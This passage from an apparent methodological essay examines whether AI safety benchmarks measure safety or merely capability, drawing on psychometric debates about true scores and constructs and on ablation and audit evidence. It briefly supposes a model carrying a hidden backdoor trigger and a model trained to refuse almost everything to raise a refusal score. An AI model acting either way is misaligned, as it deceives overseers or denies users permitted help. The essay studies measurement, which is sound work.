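Disattenuation estimates the correlation between true scores, not between the constructs, which are the properties that the tests are meant to measure. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2002), in *True scores, latent variables, and constructs*, raised this objection to a 1999 article in which Schmidt and Hunter recommended routine correction in theory testing. They argued that Schmidt and Hunter implicitly treat true scores as construct scores, which confuses reliability with validity. For example, a benchmark that counts every apology as a refusal can be reliable without being valid.

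Borsboom and Mellenbergh also argue that equating true scores with constructs contradicts test theory itself. Consider a test for a hidden backdoor, a trigger that makes a model misbehave. Suppose the test flags models with a backdoor in 80% of runs and models without one in 30%. Their true scores are 0.8 and 0.3, but a backdoor is either present or absent, so the construct's values would be 1 and 0. True scores can't equal these values as long as the test makes mistakes.

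That inconsistency has little effect on a correlation, because in this example the true scores still separate the two kinds of model perfectly. More seriously, the classical model is poorly suited to detecting whether a test measures one property or several. Researchers can compute a corrected correlation even for a true score that mixes truthfulness with reading skill. Borsboom and Mellenbergh recommend modern test theory, which includes the latent-variable models described above. Those models can show that a set of scores has several dimensions, but researchers still have to work out what each dimension is.

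Schmidt later defended the correction. In *Are True Scores and Construct Scores the Same?*, Schmidt, Le and Oh (2013) simulated tests whose scores were distributed differently from the construct. When the construct was normally distributed and the true scores weren't, the correlation between them fell by 0.02 on average. When neither was normal, it fell by 0.05. They conclude that true-score correlations usually only modestly understate correlations between constructs.

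Even a modest loss matters when the question is whether two properties are the same. If two benchmarks both measure capability, and each one's true scores correlate with it at 0.95, falling short of 1 for unrelated reasons, the true scores correlate with each other at 0.95², or about 0.90. Schmidt and colleagues warn that this can lead researchers to treat one construct as two. Their simulations varied only the shapes of the distributions, so they don't settle the dispute over safety benchmarks, whose critics doubt that the tests measure the intended property.

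### Distinct from capability, but not necessarily safety

If part of a safety benchmark's reliable variance is unrelated to the capability score, that part doesn't necessarily reflect safety. Much of the variance in MATH scores is also unrelated to the other capability benchmarks, even though MATH doesn't measure safety.

The unexplained part of a safety score could come from an ability that the capability benchmarks don't test, such as the tool use that AgentHarm requires. It could also come from the answer format or from response habits, such as how readily a model answers "unsafe" on R-Judge.

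Desai and colleagues suggest removing the first principal component from every benchmark before comparing them. This could show which safety benchmarks still correlate for reasons other than general ability, but not what those reasons are. A lack of correlation would not prove the benchmarks invalid either. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not correlate.

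### Evidence that would go further

#### Changing one thing in training

A researcher can learn more by changing how a model is trained than by correlating the scores of finished models. The researcher trains two versions that differ in one respect and gives both the same safety and capability tests.

| Change | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| More safety training | Only the safety score rises | The benchmark registers something that the capability score misses |
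| More safety training | Both scores rise | The training may also have improved capability |
| More general training | Only the capability score rises | Capability alone doesn't raise the safety score, so a shared cause may explain the correlation |
| More general training | Both scores rise | The safety score depends at least partly on capability |

If the safety scores of the two versions have independent standard errors of 2 points each, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.8 points, and only a gap of more than about 5.5 points is significant. Using the same questions for both versions usually reduces this error. To show that capability didn't change, the researcher also needs a narrow confidence interval around zero for the capability difference, because a non-significant difference could mean only that the test was too noisy to detect a change.

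Some evidence of this kind exists for robustness, a model's ability to withstand attacks or unusual inputs. Ren and colleagues cite three earlier papers whose methods made models markedly more robust "without necessarily increasing general upstream capabilities". This supports the view that developers can improve some safety properties separately from capability. But jailbreak resistance already had a negative correlation with capability, so few people would have mistaken it for capability. The same experiment would be more informative for ETHICS or TruthfulQA.

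Showing that a safety score can change independently of capability doesn't prove that the score is valid. Training a model to refuse almost everything would raise its score on a refusal benchmark but might not affect its score on a mathematics test. A researcher would also need to test how the model responds to harmless requests and to harmful ones that look unlike those in the training data.

#### Comparing equally capable models

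When experiments are impossible, researchers can compare models with similar capability scores. In the audit's larger panel, o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had nearly the same capability score, but their safety scores on the misalignment test were 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19. Standard errors on that test are at most 0.05, so sampling noise can't explain these gaps.

After Wang and colleagues adjusted the safety ranks for capability, developers still differed substantially. On a scale where 1 means that the developer explains all the variation, the effect size was 0.34 for the misalignment test and 0.57 for the jailbreak test. Different approaches to safety training could produce this pattern, but so could differences in planning or tool use, which the audit's capability score omits. The comparison is therefore good evidence that MMLU and GPQA don't determine these safety scores, but weaker evidence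 that safety training does.

#### Predicting other safety outcomes

A safety benchmark is more convincing if its scores predict safety in situations its makers didn't design, after adjusting for capability. The audit's link between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test is a start, but both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. A stronger check would use a different format and grader, and ideally record how models behave in real use. None of the audit's outside tests estimates harm in deployment.

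Researchers should also check predictions on models whose results were not used to form them. Wang and colleagues added new models to check the apparent link between R-Judge's specificity and the misalignment test. When the estimate fell below 0.30, the minimum they had set for continuing, they stopped running R-Judge on further models.
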